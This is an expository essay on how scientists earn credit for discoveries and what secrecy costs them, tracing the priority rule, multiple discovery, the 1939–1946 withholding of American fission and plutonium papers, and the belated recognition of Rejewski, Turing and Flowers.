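# Credit for Discoveries Kept Secret: From GCHQ's Public-Key Cryptography to Withheld AI Research

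## How scientists earn credit, and what secrecy takes away

In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found the encryption method now called RSA. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found the method independently in 1977 and published it, and it is named after their initials.

Scientists normally earn credit for a discovery by publishing it first, but many never get the chance. Intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories classify their staff's discoveries, companies protect findings that give them a competitive advantage, and some biologists and AI researchers have held back results for fear that readers would use them to do harm. These are all withheld findings, meaning results that their holders decide not to publish, in whole or in part. The person who made a withheld finding may have done excellent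 work but have nothing to show a prize committee or a new employer. If someone else later makes the same discovery and is free to publish it, they get the recognition and the rewards.

### The priority rule

Priority is the recognised claim to have made a discovery first. Philosophers of science call the custom of rewarding it the priority rule, which Schneider and Rubin (2021), in *Priority and Privilege in Scientific Discovery*, describe as the idea that credit for a discovery should "properly belong to whoever is truly first to produce it". In practice this means the first to publish, because colleagues have no other way of knowing who was first. The philosopher Felipe Romero (2017), who criticises the arrangement, writes that the first scientist gets prestige and that runners-up get little or nothing. Arizona State University's *How evolution can change science for the better* (2021),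 a report on a model of scientific competition, adds prizes and career opportunities to the winner's rewards. A well-known paper helps its author win a post, and the post brings the grants and students that make further papers possible. Career credit is recognition that people can see and use when deciding on jobs, promotion, funding or prizes.

When both parties publish, the runner-up can get more than "little or nothing." Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached equivalent answers to the same problem in logic in 1936, by different methods, and the Church–Turing thesis is named after both. A scientist who makes a discovery first but keeps it secret may get less credit than a runner-up who publishes.

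The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of how scientists earn credit in "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957). He began with disputes over who came first, such as Newton's with Hooke over optics and celestial mechanics and with Leibniz over the calculus. He argued that vanity could not fully explain these disputes, because modest people fought too, and bystanders with nothing to gain joined in with the indignation people feel when someone has broken a norm. His explanation was that science as an institution prizes originality above all but leaves the originator with almost no property. Once scientists publish a result, anyone may use it, and they keep only other people's acknowledgement that it came from them. The highest form of acknowledgement is naming the discovery after its discoverer, as with Hooke's law or Planck's constant. On this account, scientists receive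 recognition in exchange for giving their results away, which a scientist under orders of secrecy cannot do.

Economists reached a similar conclusion by asking how a society should pay for knowledge. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, contrasted scientists, who add to a stock of knowledge open to everyone, with technologists, who pursue private returns on what they discover. They developed the argument in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). Once a result is public, any number of people can use it without using it up, so its discoverer can hardly charge for it and a market would pay too little for such work. A public patron cannot simply pay for effort either, because nobody can observe how hard a theorist is thinking. But the patron can see which published results other experts accept and who published them first. Paying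 for priority therefore gives researchers a reason both to hurry and to disclose. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1997), in *On Institutions that Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, describe the priority rule as an incentive scheme for disclosure and contrast it with patents and copyrights, which protect knowledge as a private good.

The philosopher Michael Strevens asked why the reward should go only to the first to make a discovery, however close the others were. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) treats the rule as a way to spread researchers efficiently over competing lines of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two laboratories seek the same result by different routes, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with 30%. If society rewarded every success, the better route would be twice as attractive as the other. Under the priority rule,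 a laboratory is rewarded only if it succeeds alone or before its rival. If each is equally likely to be first when both succeed, their chances of reward are 51% and 21%, a ratio of about 2.4 to one. The rule therefore draws more researchers to the better route, which is good for society provided that a second success adds little to the first.

That proviso fails when the first success is secret. The public gained nothing from Cocks's discovery while GCHQ kept it secret, and nearly everything from the later discovery by Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. Strevens's reasoning, like that of Dasgupta and David, would therefore give the reward to those three, even if everyone knew that Cocks was first. Anyone who wants to credit a secret discoverer needs another reason, such as fairness to the person who did the work, or a wish to keep good people in jobs where they are not allowed to publish. The theory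 is least helpful when a researcher keeps a dangerous result quiet, because the silence itself benefits the public and the rule does not reward silence.

Romero points out that Strevens's argument assumes the first result is sound. If many published findings fail to replicate, a second success is valuable, and a rule that gives no credit for it discourages people from checking. Schneider and Rubin object that Strevens idealised how scientists receive credit. Individual scientists assign it, they may disagree about who was first, and their position in a network of colleagues affects whose claim they hear about.

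### Four parts of credit

A journal article does several things at once, so scientists seldom have to distinguish them. Its date settles who was first, and its byline shows whose work it was. It lets referees and then readers check whether the result is true, and it lets employers and committees see the work and act on it. Secrecy can remove any one of these functions without removing the others.

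When work is kept secret, the date of discovery is the easiest part of a claim to credit to preserve. A laboratory notebook or internal memorandum records it, and an author can have a trusted outsider certify when a document existed without letting the outsider read it. But the employer often holds this evidence and may lose it or decline to release it.

Secrecy does more harm to the checking of results. Only colleagues with permission can examine a secret result, and they may be too few, or too close to the author, to catch an error. Rediscovery harms the first discoverer but also helps by confirming the result. Merton counted this confirmation among the functions of repeated discovery, as *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog essay on his work, explains. The published work of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, and the long scrutiny it received, showed publicly that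 Cocks had been right.

Henry Cavendish's case shows that a scientist can be credited with a discovery that is still named after someone else. Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, left much of his work unpublished out of reticence, though no state or company forbade him to publish it. Merton cited him because others later made the same discoveries. In 1879 James Clerk Maxwell published Cavendish's electrical papers, which showed that Cavendish had anticipated results by then named after Coulomb and Ohm. Historians accept the dates of his work and physicists accept the results, but the laws have kept Coulomb's and Ohm's names.

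A hiring committee can consider only work it can see when it meets, so a disclosure that comes after retirement is too late to win anyone a post. Managers inside an agency or company can read a secret report and promote its author, though, so a researcher may have a successful career there without having any record outside. That makes it harder to leave, which helps explain why economists have found scientists willing to give up some pay for the right to publish.

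### Who decides, and when the secret ends

Under state secrecy, the government decides what can be published, and the author has little say. The rules bind staff and contractors, usually under criminal penalty. They can also bind outsiders, since in some countries the government can issue a secrecy order that forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. A document stays secret until the government declassifies it, which means allowing it to be made public. That can take decades, and some documents are never declassified.

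Commercial secrecy rests on a contract, which leaves more room to bargain. In *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, Gans, Murray and Stern (2013) start from a conflict between scientists, whose "taste for science" includes a wish to publish, and their employers, who can lose their advantage over competitors if they allow it. One of several ways to settle this conflict is a patent, which makes the invention public under the inventor's name in return for a temporary monopoly. Without a patent or a paper, a company can keep its method secret for as long as it is able and never has to disclose it. Often the secrecy ends because a rival works out the method independently.

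When a result is withheld for fear of misuse, it is not settled who decides. The decision may be made by an author alone, a co-author, a journal editor, a funder, or an employer after a hazard review, in which an organisation checks before publication whether a result could help someone do serious harm. Researchers often withhold only part of the result, announcing what they achieved but not how. The secrecy could end when defences catch up or somebody else publishes, but in most cases no office is responsible for reconsidering the decision. There is also less money to reward the discoverer. A state or a company gains from its own secrets and can pay the discoverer out of the gain, whereas the people a cautious biologist protects do not know they have been protected. Motives can also mix, since a company that judges a result too dangerous to publish may also want to keep it from competitors.

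### Why a delay becomes a permanent loss

Secrecy can take credit away from a discoverer, not just delay it, because someone else may make the same discovery before the secret is released. Merton thought that almost any discovery could be made by more than one person. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote of thousands of cases in which scientists working independently had found similar things, sometimes at about the same time and sometimes years apart. He thought that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. He also noted how badly scientists take the news that a result of long, hard work is "only" a rediscovery. He observed that the idea of multiple discovery was itself an example, since people had been rediscovering it for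 centuries.

Merton's evidence consisted largely of lists. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled about 150 cases in 1922, and Merton's own collection ran to 264. Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists prove independent rediscovery can happen but don't show how often it does, because nobody has listed the discoveries that only one person made. Merton's answer to this problem, quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), was that all discoveries are "in principle, potential multiples", and that the single discovery is the exception that needs explaining. Usually, he thought, publication had stopped the others from finishing. The historian John Hedley Brooke finds one argument for this somewhat plausible, that scientists who worry so much about priority evidently believe someone is close behind them. But a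 claim about what rivals would have found is very hard to refute, and Merton himself called the hypothesis apparently incorrigible.

Secret discoveries offer a better test than the lists do, because no publication stops rivals from making the same discoveries themselves. An archive of old secrets would show what share of them other people later found. But governments open such archives selectively, and the secrets that become famous are the ones that were rediscovered.

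Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to replace the lists with data on citations. They used the disruption index, which scores how far a paper displaces the work it builds on:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper and none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high score means readers have stopped going back to the older work. Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and treated those that displaced the same most-cited reference as multiple discoveries. Breakthroughs did come in groups, but the group sizes did not follow the Poisson distribution, as they would if each discovery attracted finders at random and at the same rate. Most groups were small and a few were very large. The same long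 tail appeared in Merton's cases, in 1,434 cases that the psychologist Dean Simonton had spent a decade assembling, and in 880 from a databank of protein structures.

One weakness of the method is that it infers independence from citations. Li and colleagues treat the 1953 paper by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as a proposal of the double helix independent of Watson and Crick's, although Watson had seen one of the X-ray photographs from Franklin's work before he and Crick built their model. The method can also miss genuine pairs. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (a 2025 preprint) points out that when one of two twin papers cites the other, the index treats later papers that cite both as relying on older work, which lowers the score. Like Li and colleagues, it concludes that simultaneous discoveries may be commonplace, but neither study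 gives a reliable figure for how common they are.

Secrets last so long that even a modest rate of rediscovery is enough to deprive a scientist of credit. If others find a result at a steady average rate of r times a year, the chance that nobody has found it after T years is e^(−rT). Cocks's discovery stayed secret for 24 years, and others found it after about four. If the average wait for rediscovery is four years, the chance that nobody finds a result in 24 years is e^(−6), or one in 400. If the average wait is 50 years, the chance is 62%. The long tail suggests that rates differ a great deal from one discovery to another, so a secret result in a neglected area may well remain unclaimed until its author can publish. Results that many people are looking for are rediscovered quickly, and those are mostly the ones that bring posts and prizes.

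## Nuclear physicists hold back their papers, 1939–1951

In 1939 and 1940 a few nuclear physicists, without any government order, tried to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing work on uranium fission because they feared Germany would use the results to build an atomic bomb. They knew that colleagues who held back papers risked losing credit for their discoveries, so they looked for a way to keep the work secret and still protect that credit. Their first plan, in spring 1939, failed when a French team declined to join. From 1940, a committee of American physicists ran a second plan, which kept many papers out of print until after the war. Two of the scientists who wrote one of those papers shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

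### Szilard's plan to delay printing

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Germany in 1933, soon after Hitler took power. In London that September, it occurred to him that if an element split when hit by a neutron and released two neutrons, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. He had read an H. G. Wells novel about a war with atomic bombs and wanted to keep the idea secret. As Szilard explained in *Reminiscences* (1968), British law let an inventor keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so he gave his patent on the idea to the Admiralty without payment. It stayed sealed from 1936 until 1949.

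In 1935 Leo Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart's history based on the physicists' own papers, describes the cool British response to his ideas. The British thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the elements he then had in mind. They also found secrecy alien to science and suspected that he had taken out a patent to make money.

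In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that neutrons could split uranium. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released more than one new neutron, and two groups set out to look for these neutrons. One was at Columbia University, where the leading nuclear physicist was Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy. The other was in Paris, under Frédéric Joliot. When Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi told him that Szilard thought they should keep such work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put the chance at about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

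On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that he might later cable to propose restrictions on publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. In Weart's view, Joliot therefore had every reason to expect Fermi to publish first if the French held back.

Both groups had found the neutrons by mid-March. The Columbia physicists sent two papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued with Fermi about whether to let the journal print them. Fermi held that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority. Szilard and Teller outvoted him, and he arranged to ask the journal for an indefinite delay. Then the three learned that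 *Nature* had just printed the French team's report of the neutrons. Fermi thought this left no secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per split, on which a chain reaction depended. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

While Pegram thought it over, Szilard and Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, drafted a cable to Hans Halban, a friend of Weisskopf's who worked with Joliot. Weisskopf sent it on 31 March. He reported that American authors had agreed to delay papers already submitted, and asked whether Joliot would do the same. He proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, but that the journals delay printing them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, the physicists would circulate their results in manuscript among cooperating laboratories in America,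 England, France and Denmark.

Szilard had wanted to share results among chosen laboratories since 1935, but the use of journals was new. Weart explains that authors would submit their papers "not for publication but to certify priority of discovery". Editors would record when each manuscript arrived to establish who was first, and physicists in the other laboratories could check the result and build on it. Anyone outside the circle, including most people who award posts and grants, would not see the papers.

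Szilard also thought the arrangement would put pressure on anyone who stayed out. He told Fermi that if the Americans persisted, Joliot would have to join them, because they could read his results and he could not read theirs. But a laboratory that published while the others waited would get the public credit. Eugene Wigner, a Princeton physicist who was helping Szilard, raised this problem when he asked the British physicist Paul Dirac for support. He wrote that the Americans were willing to cooperate but realised that their interests might suffer if scientists elsewhere published and they did not.

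The plan won more support than Szilard's earlier efforts had. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised to back it, and its organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to check with him before publishing. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. John Tate, who saw nearly every important physics paper written in the United States as editor of the *Physical Review*, joined too. By early April the organisers were mainly waiting for an answer from Paris.

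### Why the French refused

Joliot's team cabled on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news agency, Science Service, had already told the press about the Carnegie group's work. Szilard replied that the Carnegie group had seen only delayed neutrons, which fragments of the split atoms give off some seconds afterwards, and that these were harmless. He asked again whether the French would wait. Joliot answered that he favored publishing now. On 7 April the team sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which the journal printed on 22 April.

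Joliot explained himself in a letter of 19 April, preserved with his correspondence with Szilard. He wrote that people whom Szilard had not warned were also working on the question, and that journals and newspapers in France and abroad had already explained how much energy fission might release. He called these his only reasons. He accepted an agreement in principle, but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the subject. He mentioned neither credit nor money. The evidence for those motives is what members of the team recalled later, some of it in testimony that Lew Kowarski, the third member, gave to a patent compensation board in 1967. Recollections nearly thirty years old are weaker evidence than a letter written the same month, although Joliot may have left his less noble reasons out of the letter.

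One reason the team recalled was the fear that others would publish and eclipse them while they kept quiet. They believed that laboratories everywhere were working on fission neutrons. Weart finds that only one other group, at Columbia, was then doing a similar experiment, and it was offering to wait. The team's fear was exaggerated, but Fermi's letter had given them grounds for it.

They also worried about money. Like most physicists then, they thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all, and expected nuclear power for industry much sooner. They would need funds to develop it, which they thought would be hard to raise if others made the discoveries first. Szilard's plan did not solve this problem, because funders could not see the dates in an editor's files.

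The team doubted the pact itself. As far as they knew, its backers were two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, though it had stronger support by the time they answered. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands, and Bohr had made much the same objection.

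On 16 March the American news agency Science Service had wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of what the Carnegie group had announced in February. The Carnegie group had seen only the delayed neutrons, and the French had published first on the neutrons that mattered. Weart thinks the French team had very likely read the agency's report. The physicist Henry Smyth also blamed the Carnegie work in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official history of the bomb project. He wrote that Joliot refused "apparently" because one American letter had gone to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. But Szilard corrected the misunderstanding within a day or so, and Joliot still said no. The mistake probably reinforced a decision that the team would have made anyway.

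Joliot also believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle, but he told Szilard he could accept an agreement covering every laboratory. Once war began in September, the French withheld their fission work, as the British did.

Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish, partly because of another misunderstanding. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that the news had already spread. In fact Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence. Tate and Mitchell, the editor and the publications manager, had scheduled Szilard's own paper for the *Physical Review* of 1 April. It appeared on 15 April, so the whole effort delayed it by two weeks. The French estimate had a larger effect, because it led to official research on nuclear energy in Britain and Germany. After reading it, the physicist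 George Thomson set out to warn the British government, and scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office.

### Papers withheld one at a time

Szilard tried again with the American government. President Roosevelt had set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, after receiving a letter drafted by Szilard and signed by Albert Einstein. Szilard asked Briggs to do something about secrecy, and this time he also asked for money. For a physicist "who has not yet made a name for himself", he wrote, not publishing was a sacrifice that deserved compensation. He suggested adding to the physicist's university salary, perhaps from a special fund. Weart presumes that Szilard was answering objections from younger men at Columbia.

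The request addressed a weakness in the 1939 plan. A certified date helped an established scientist, who could wait for recognition, but a young one needed papers to get a post. Extra pay would have replaced some of his lost income but given him nothing to show an employer. Briggs's committee did nothing about the request. At a meeting in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists could censor themselves.

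By then Szilard had already held back a paper. In February 1940 he had sent the *Physical Review* his calculations for a reactor made of uranium and carbon, and asked Tate not to print them until he agreed. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government, planning to publish unless officials asked him not to and took up the research themselves. Einstein wrote in a letter for the White House that the work would be published unless someone held it up. Tate accepted the paper that April and asked Szilard to shorten it. Briggs met Szilard on 27 April and asked for a further delay, and in May Szilard told the journal to keep holding the paper.

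In late April Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to withhold his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, which was already in proof. Szilard had wanted compensation for physicists like Anderson, but there was none to offer him.

Anderson and Fermi had also measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few, so a reactor could use it as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper, but he later did so at Pegram's request. German scientists made their own measurement later that year, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the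 war. If he is right, Fermi and Anderson did more good by keeping the figure secret than they could have by publishing it, though the priority rule gives them no credit for that.

At the end of May, Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". Most natural uranium is U238, the isotope that is hard to split. Turner pointed out that in a reactor U238 would absorb neutrons and turn, in steps, into a new element, which he predicted would be fissionable. This was plutonium, the material used in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, implying an official effort to hold such papers back, and persuaded Turner to ask the *Physical Review* for a delay.

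Szilard could only approach people he knew about, and no one had asked Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley to keep quiet. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed their letter reporting that they had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Neptunium is the step before plutonium in Turner's scheme, but they had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication. The letter established McMillan and Abelson's priority immediately, while Turner's paper remained unpublished in Tate's files.

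### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a way to reach all the authors at once through the journals. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and belonged to a division of its research council. Smyth dates his proposal for a censorship committee to a meeting in April 1940. According to Weart, he succeeded around the beginning of June, when the council set up a committee on publications with Breit in charge of a subcommittee on uranium. He began writing to journal editors without waiting for further authority.

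An editor who was unsure whether a paper on fission was safe to print sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, who chaired the parent committee. Breit mailed it to the members of his subcommittee, who included Briggs, Pegram, Wigner and the chemist Harold Urey, and after they commented he told the editor their decision. The journal printed harmless papers and held back sensitive ones, which the committee circulated to a limited number of people working on the subject. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, as a book or in some other form, each with its original date and a suitable acknowledgment of its author's public spirit.

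Szilard had wanted to certify dates in 1939, and Breit added the acknowledgment. The date would show readers that an author had been early, and the acknowledgment would explain why the paper had come out late and thank the author for holding it back. The idea suited Breit. In the memoir *Gregory Breit*, his former student Hull (1998) recalls that Breit was more conscientious than most about giving due credit and equally insistent that others give it.

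Within a few weeks Breit's group controlled American publication on fission. The scheme was voluntary, and Smyth praised the physicists for their complete cooperation. Ernest Lawrence, who led nuclear physics at Berkeley, wrote to Breit while German troops were defeating France. He said he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Breit had an easier task than Szilard had in 1939, because British, French and German physicists were no longer publishing on fission. An American who withheld a paper was much less likely to lose credit to a European, and rivals at home were subject to the same committee.

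As the war went on, most American physicists moved into military research and few papers reached the committee. That may also have reduced the need for Szilard's compensation fund, because a physicist on a war project drew a salary and the people who decided on his next job could read his secret reports. Smyth hoped the journals would print at least parts of the withheld papers after the war, so that the physicists who wrote them could receive "proper professional credit".

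### The plutonium papers

In January 1941 Glenn Seaborg, McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl submitted a letter to the *Physical Review*. They had bombarded uranium with deuterium nuclei and produced neptunium, some of which decayed into what they suspected was a new element, number 94. In March Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy sent a second letter confirming the discovery of the element, which they later named plutonium. The journal withheld both letters.

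Robert Garisto, an editor at the American Physical Society, found the correspondence about their release and describes it in APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). On 5 March 1946 Tate wrote to Edward Condon, the society's president, that he was sending 18 withheld letters and articles to be printed, and gave him the chance to object. The authors had told Tate they were in favour. Condon agreed that further delay served no purpose, but he worried about what he called "spy scare hysteria" and suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had led the committee on declassifying the bomb project's research. Tate told Tolman that everything in the letters had already been indicated in Smyth's official history.

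Tolman replied on 4 April that such an article belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor was legally required to consult anyone. He still advised Tate to ask the officer in charge of declassification as a precaution, since a paper might breach the Espionage Act. Tolman's letter reached the journal on 8 April, but Garisto found no evidence of whether Tate took the advice. Many of the papers, including both on plutonium, appeared in the April issue.

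Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry five years later, ten years after submitting their letter. Their prize is a strong example of credit surviving secrecy, although McMillan's letter on neptunium had also been published in 1940 despite the effort to withhold such papers. Turner, who had predicted that a reactor would produce plutonium and that plutonium would be fissionable, did not share the prize. Weart nevertheless lists the prediction under Turner's name among the discoveries behind the bomb.

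### Why these authors kept their credit

The *Physical Review* was well suited to holding secret papers. It received almost all the important American work, and Tate was its editor both when the papers arrived and when he released them. He had dated manuscripts, knew why they had not appeared, and could print them without asking the authors to prove anything. His correspondence with Breit about the withheld papers survives at the Library of Congress, according to *Physical Review records*, an American Institute of Physics catalogue entry. However, no one seriously tested the dates, because no rival had published a claim to plutonium. By 1946 its importance was widely known, and a prize committee could learn who had discovered it without an editor's files.

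The physicists' results also stayed secret for only about five years. If rediscovery takes four years on average, the chance that nobody else finds a result between January 1941 and April 1946 is about 27%, compared with one in 400 over Cocks's 24 years. But the war probably protected their credit more than the short delay did. Weart lists groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union that all worked out, between June 1939 and February 1940, that a reactor would run if someone found a suitable moderator, and none of them published it. British scientists were also interested in plutonium, and Smyth cites a December 1940 letter in which Cockcroft suggested investigating it. Rediscovery seems to have been common, but the rediscoverers were under the same pressure to keep quiet. Scientists don't have this protection when only their own side is keeping the secret, because rediscoverers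 elsewhere are free to publish.

Szilard's own paper fared less well. In May 1946 he sent Tate a shortened version, along with a page he had corrected a few days after submitting the original. He was not sure he had ever sent the journal the correction, but in 1940 he had mailed himself a photocopy of it, postmarked 21 February. He offered this as proof and suggested changing the paper's date from 16 to 21 February. In July the editors refused the revised version and said they would print only the original text. This was sensible for a paper dated 1940, since an author rewriting it in 1946 could easily add things he had learned in between. In August they agreed to include the postmarked page and said a few notes dated 1946 might be acceptable if they kept readers from being misled.

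By then the Army had asked Szilard not to publish for the time being, and had mentioned Patent Office objections that he did not understand. The government had filed a patent application in his name and might need the postmarked page for that as well, so Szilard asked Tate to return it by registered mail. Szilard had proposed using journals to certify priority, and the *Physical Review* dated and accepted his paper but never printed it. It came out instead as a declassified government report.

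The postmarked page was a homemade version of a sealed deposit, a dated, closed document that an author leaves with a trusted body to prove priority later. Some academies of sciences accept them. A sealed deposit suits someone who works alone or does not trust an editor, because nobody has to read it, which lowers the risk of a leak. But that also means nobody can check the result, use it, or recommend its author for a job, and the deposit proves priority only if someone remembers to open it. By contrast, Tate had read Szilard's paper in 1940 and judged it worth printing, and Breit's committee passed withheld papers to the people best able to use them.

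## Codebreakers and weapons scientists, 1940–2001

The American physicists who withheld papers on fission saw many of them in print by 1946. Codebreakers and weapons designers waited decades for their work to become public, because their governments thought the methods were still useful or dangerous after the war. Britain began to release the work of Bletchley Park, its wartime codebreaking centre, in the 1970s. Many of the centre's leading figures had died by then, as Singh points out in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*. In the United States, Richard Garwin's part in the first hydrogen bomb was little known for half a century. Meanwhile the public credited people whose work it knew about, and did not always change its mind when the facts came out.

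### The first break of Enigma

Marian Rejewski, a mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau, broke the German army's Enigma machine in December 1932. Enigma replaced each letter by sending a current through a set of wired rotors, which turned as the operator typed, so the substitution kept changing. The operator chose three letters as the starting position for his message. In those years he began by typing them twice, using a setting that every operator shared for the day, so the first and fourth letters of the message concealed the same letter. With sixty or more messages from the same day, Rejewski could work out which fourth letter went with each first letter for the whole alphabet. He treated these tables as permutations (rearrangements of the alphabet) and wrote equations in which the unknowns included the wiring of the rotors. The equations had too many unknowns until French intelligence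 supplied two months of German settings, which it had bought from an official in Berlin. Rejewski then solved the equations and reconstructed the military machine without ever having seen one.

Marian Rejewski and two colleagues, Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski, read German Enigma messages for much of the period from 1933 to 1938. In July 1939, five weeks before Germany invaded Poland, the Poles gave the British and French their methods and copies of the machine. At Bletchley Park, the mathematician Alan Turing designed a different attack that relied on guessing a stretch of the original message. It kept working after the Germans stopped typing each message's three-letter setting twice. Turing deserves credit for much of what the British read during the war, but the British began with what the Poles had given them.

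Rejewski reached Britain in 1943, where the authorities put him to work on simpler ciphers. He went home to Poland in 1946, took clerical jobs in factories and kept quiet. Nobody was well placed to reveal the secret for him, since the government he had served was gone and the British were still hiding their own part. In 1973 Gustave Bertrand, the French officer who had supplied the German settings, described the Polish work in a book. Rejewski's own account of the mathematics appeared in a Polish journal in 1980, the year he died.

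Historians now accept that Rejewski broke Enigma first, but the popular story formed around the British accounts that began to appear in 1974, and credit went mainly to people who had worked for Britain. Singh's article about codebreakers who were denied recognition credits Turing with cracking Enigma and never mentions Rejewski. *Thomas H. Flowers* (Cameron, 2018) also introduces Enigma as the code that Turing is credited with cracking.

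### Turing's statistics, published as a study of animals

Turing died in 1954, before the public knew anything about his codebreaking. By then he had received credit for one piece of his wartime mathematics, because a colleague had published it without revealing its purpose. To read the German navy's Enigma messages, Turing needed to know how often operators would pick each three-letter group in a German codebook, but he had only a sample of the groups they had used. Using each group's share of the sample as its probability would have wrongly given zero to every group that had not yet appeared.

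Suppose a sample contains N items, and nᵣ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly r times. Turing's formula replaces the count r with an adjusted count

r* = (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ

and estimates the chance of meeting a given kind as r*/N. All the kinds that have not yet appeared then share a probability of n₁/N. To take invented numbers, if a codebreaker has collected 1,000 groups and 120 of them have occurred just once, the chance that the next group will be a new one is about 12%. The groups that have appeared once are the best guide to how many he has only just missed.

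I. J. Good, who had been Turing's statistical assistant at Bletchley, published the method in *Biometrika* in 1953 as a way of estimating from a sample how common different animal species are. He attributed the formula to Turing but did not explain what Turing had wanted it for. Statisticians call it the Good–Turing method.

This worked because the formula was useful to people who knew nothing of Enigma, so Good could present it without its secret application. It also depended on Good's honesty. A less scrupulous colleague could have left Turing out, and Turing could hardly have shown his wartime papers to prove the idea was his.

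Turing got less credit for another wartime idea. To decide whether two messages shared part of their encipherment, he scored each piece of evidence by the logarithm of the factor by which it changed the odds, and added up the scores until the total was high enough. In New York in 1943, Abraham Wald developed a general theory of tests that stop once there is enough evidence, now called sequential analysis. The American military restricted his report for a time, but he published in 1945, and textbooks credit him with the subject. Good described Turing's version in 1979, and GCHQ released Turing's own wartime papers on probability in 2012. Wald's theory went further than Turing's method, so Wald would probably have received most of the credit even if Turing had been free to publish.

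### Colossus and ENIAC

Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the Post Office's research station in London, designed Colossus, an electronic machine for attacking the Lorenz cipher. Senior German commanders used this cipher to protect their messages to each other. Colossus read an intercepted message from a loop of paper tape and compared it with patterns that the German cipher machine would produce at a trial setting. It counted how often a particular combination occurred, and a count far from what chance would produce suggested that the setting was right. The first Colossus started work at Bletchley early in 1944, and ten were running by the end of the war.

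In February 1946 the University of Pennsylvania unveiled ENIAC, built by John Mauchly and Presper Eckert, and for thirty years it was widely regarded as the first electronic computer. Whether it was first depends partly on the definition of a computer. Operators could set up ENIAC for many kinds of calculation, while Flowers built Colossus for codebreaking. But nobody could argue for Colossus, because the British government kept its existence secret. Flowers burned the drawings on orders, and officials had most of the machines dismantled. Colossus was still secret in 1973, when an American court invalidated the ENIAC patent, partly because it found that Mauchly had taken ideas from an earlier machine by John Atanasoff.

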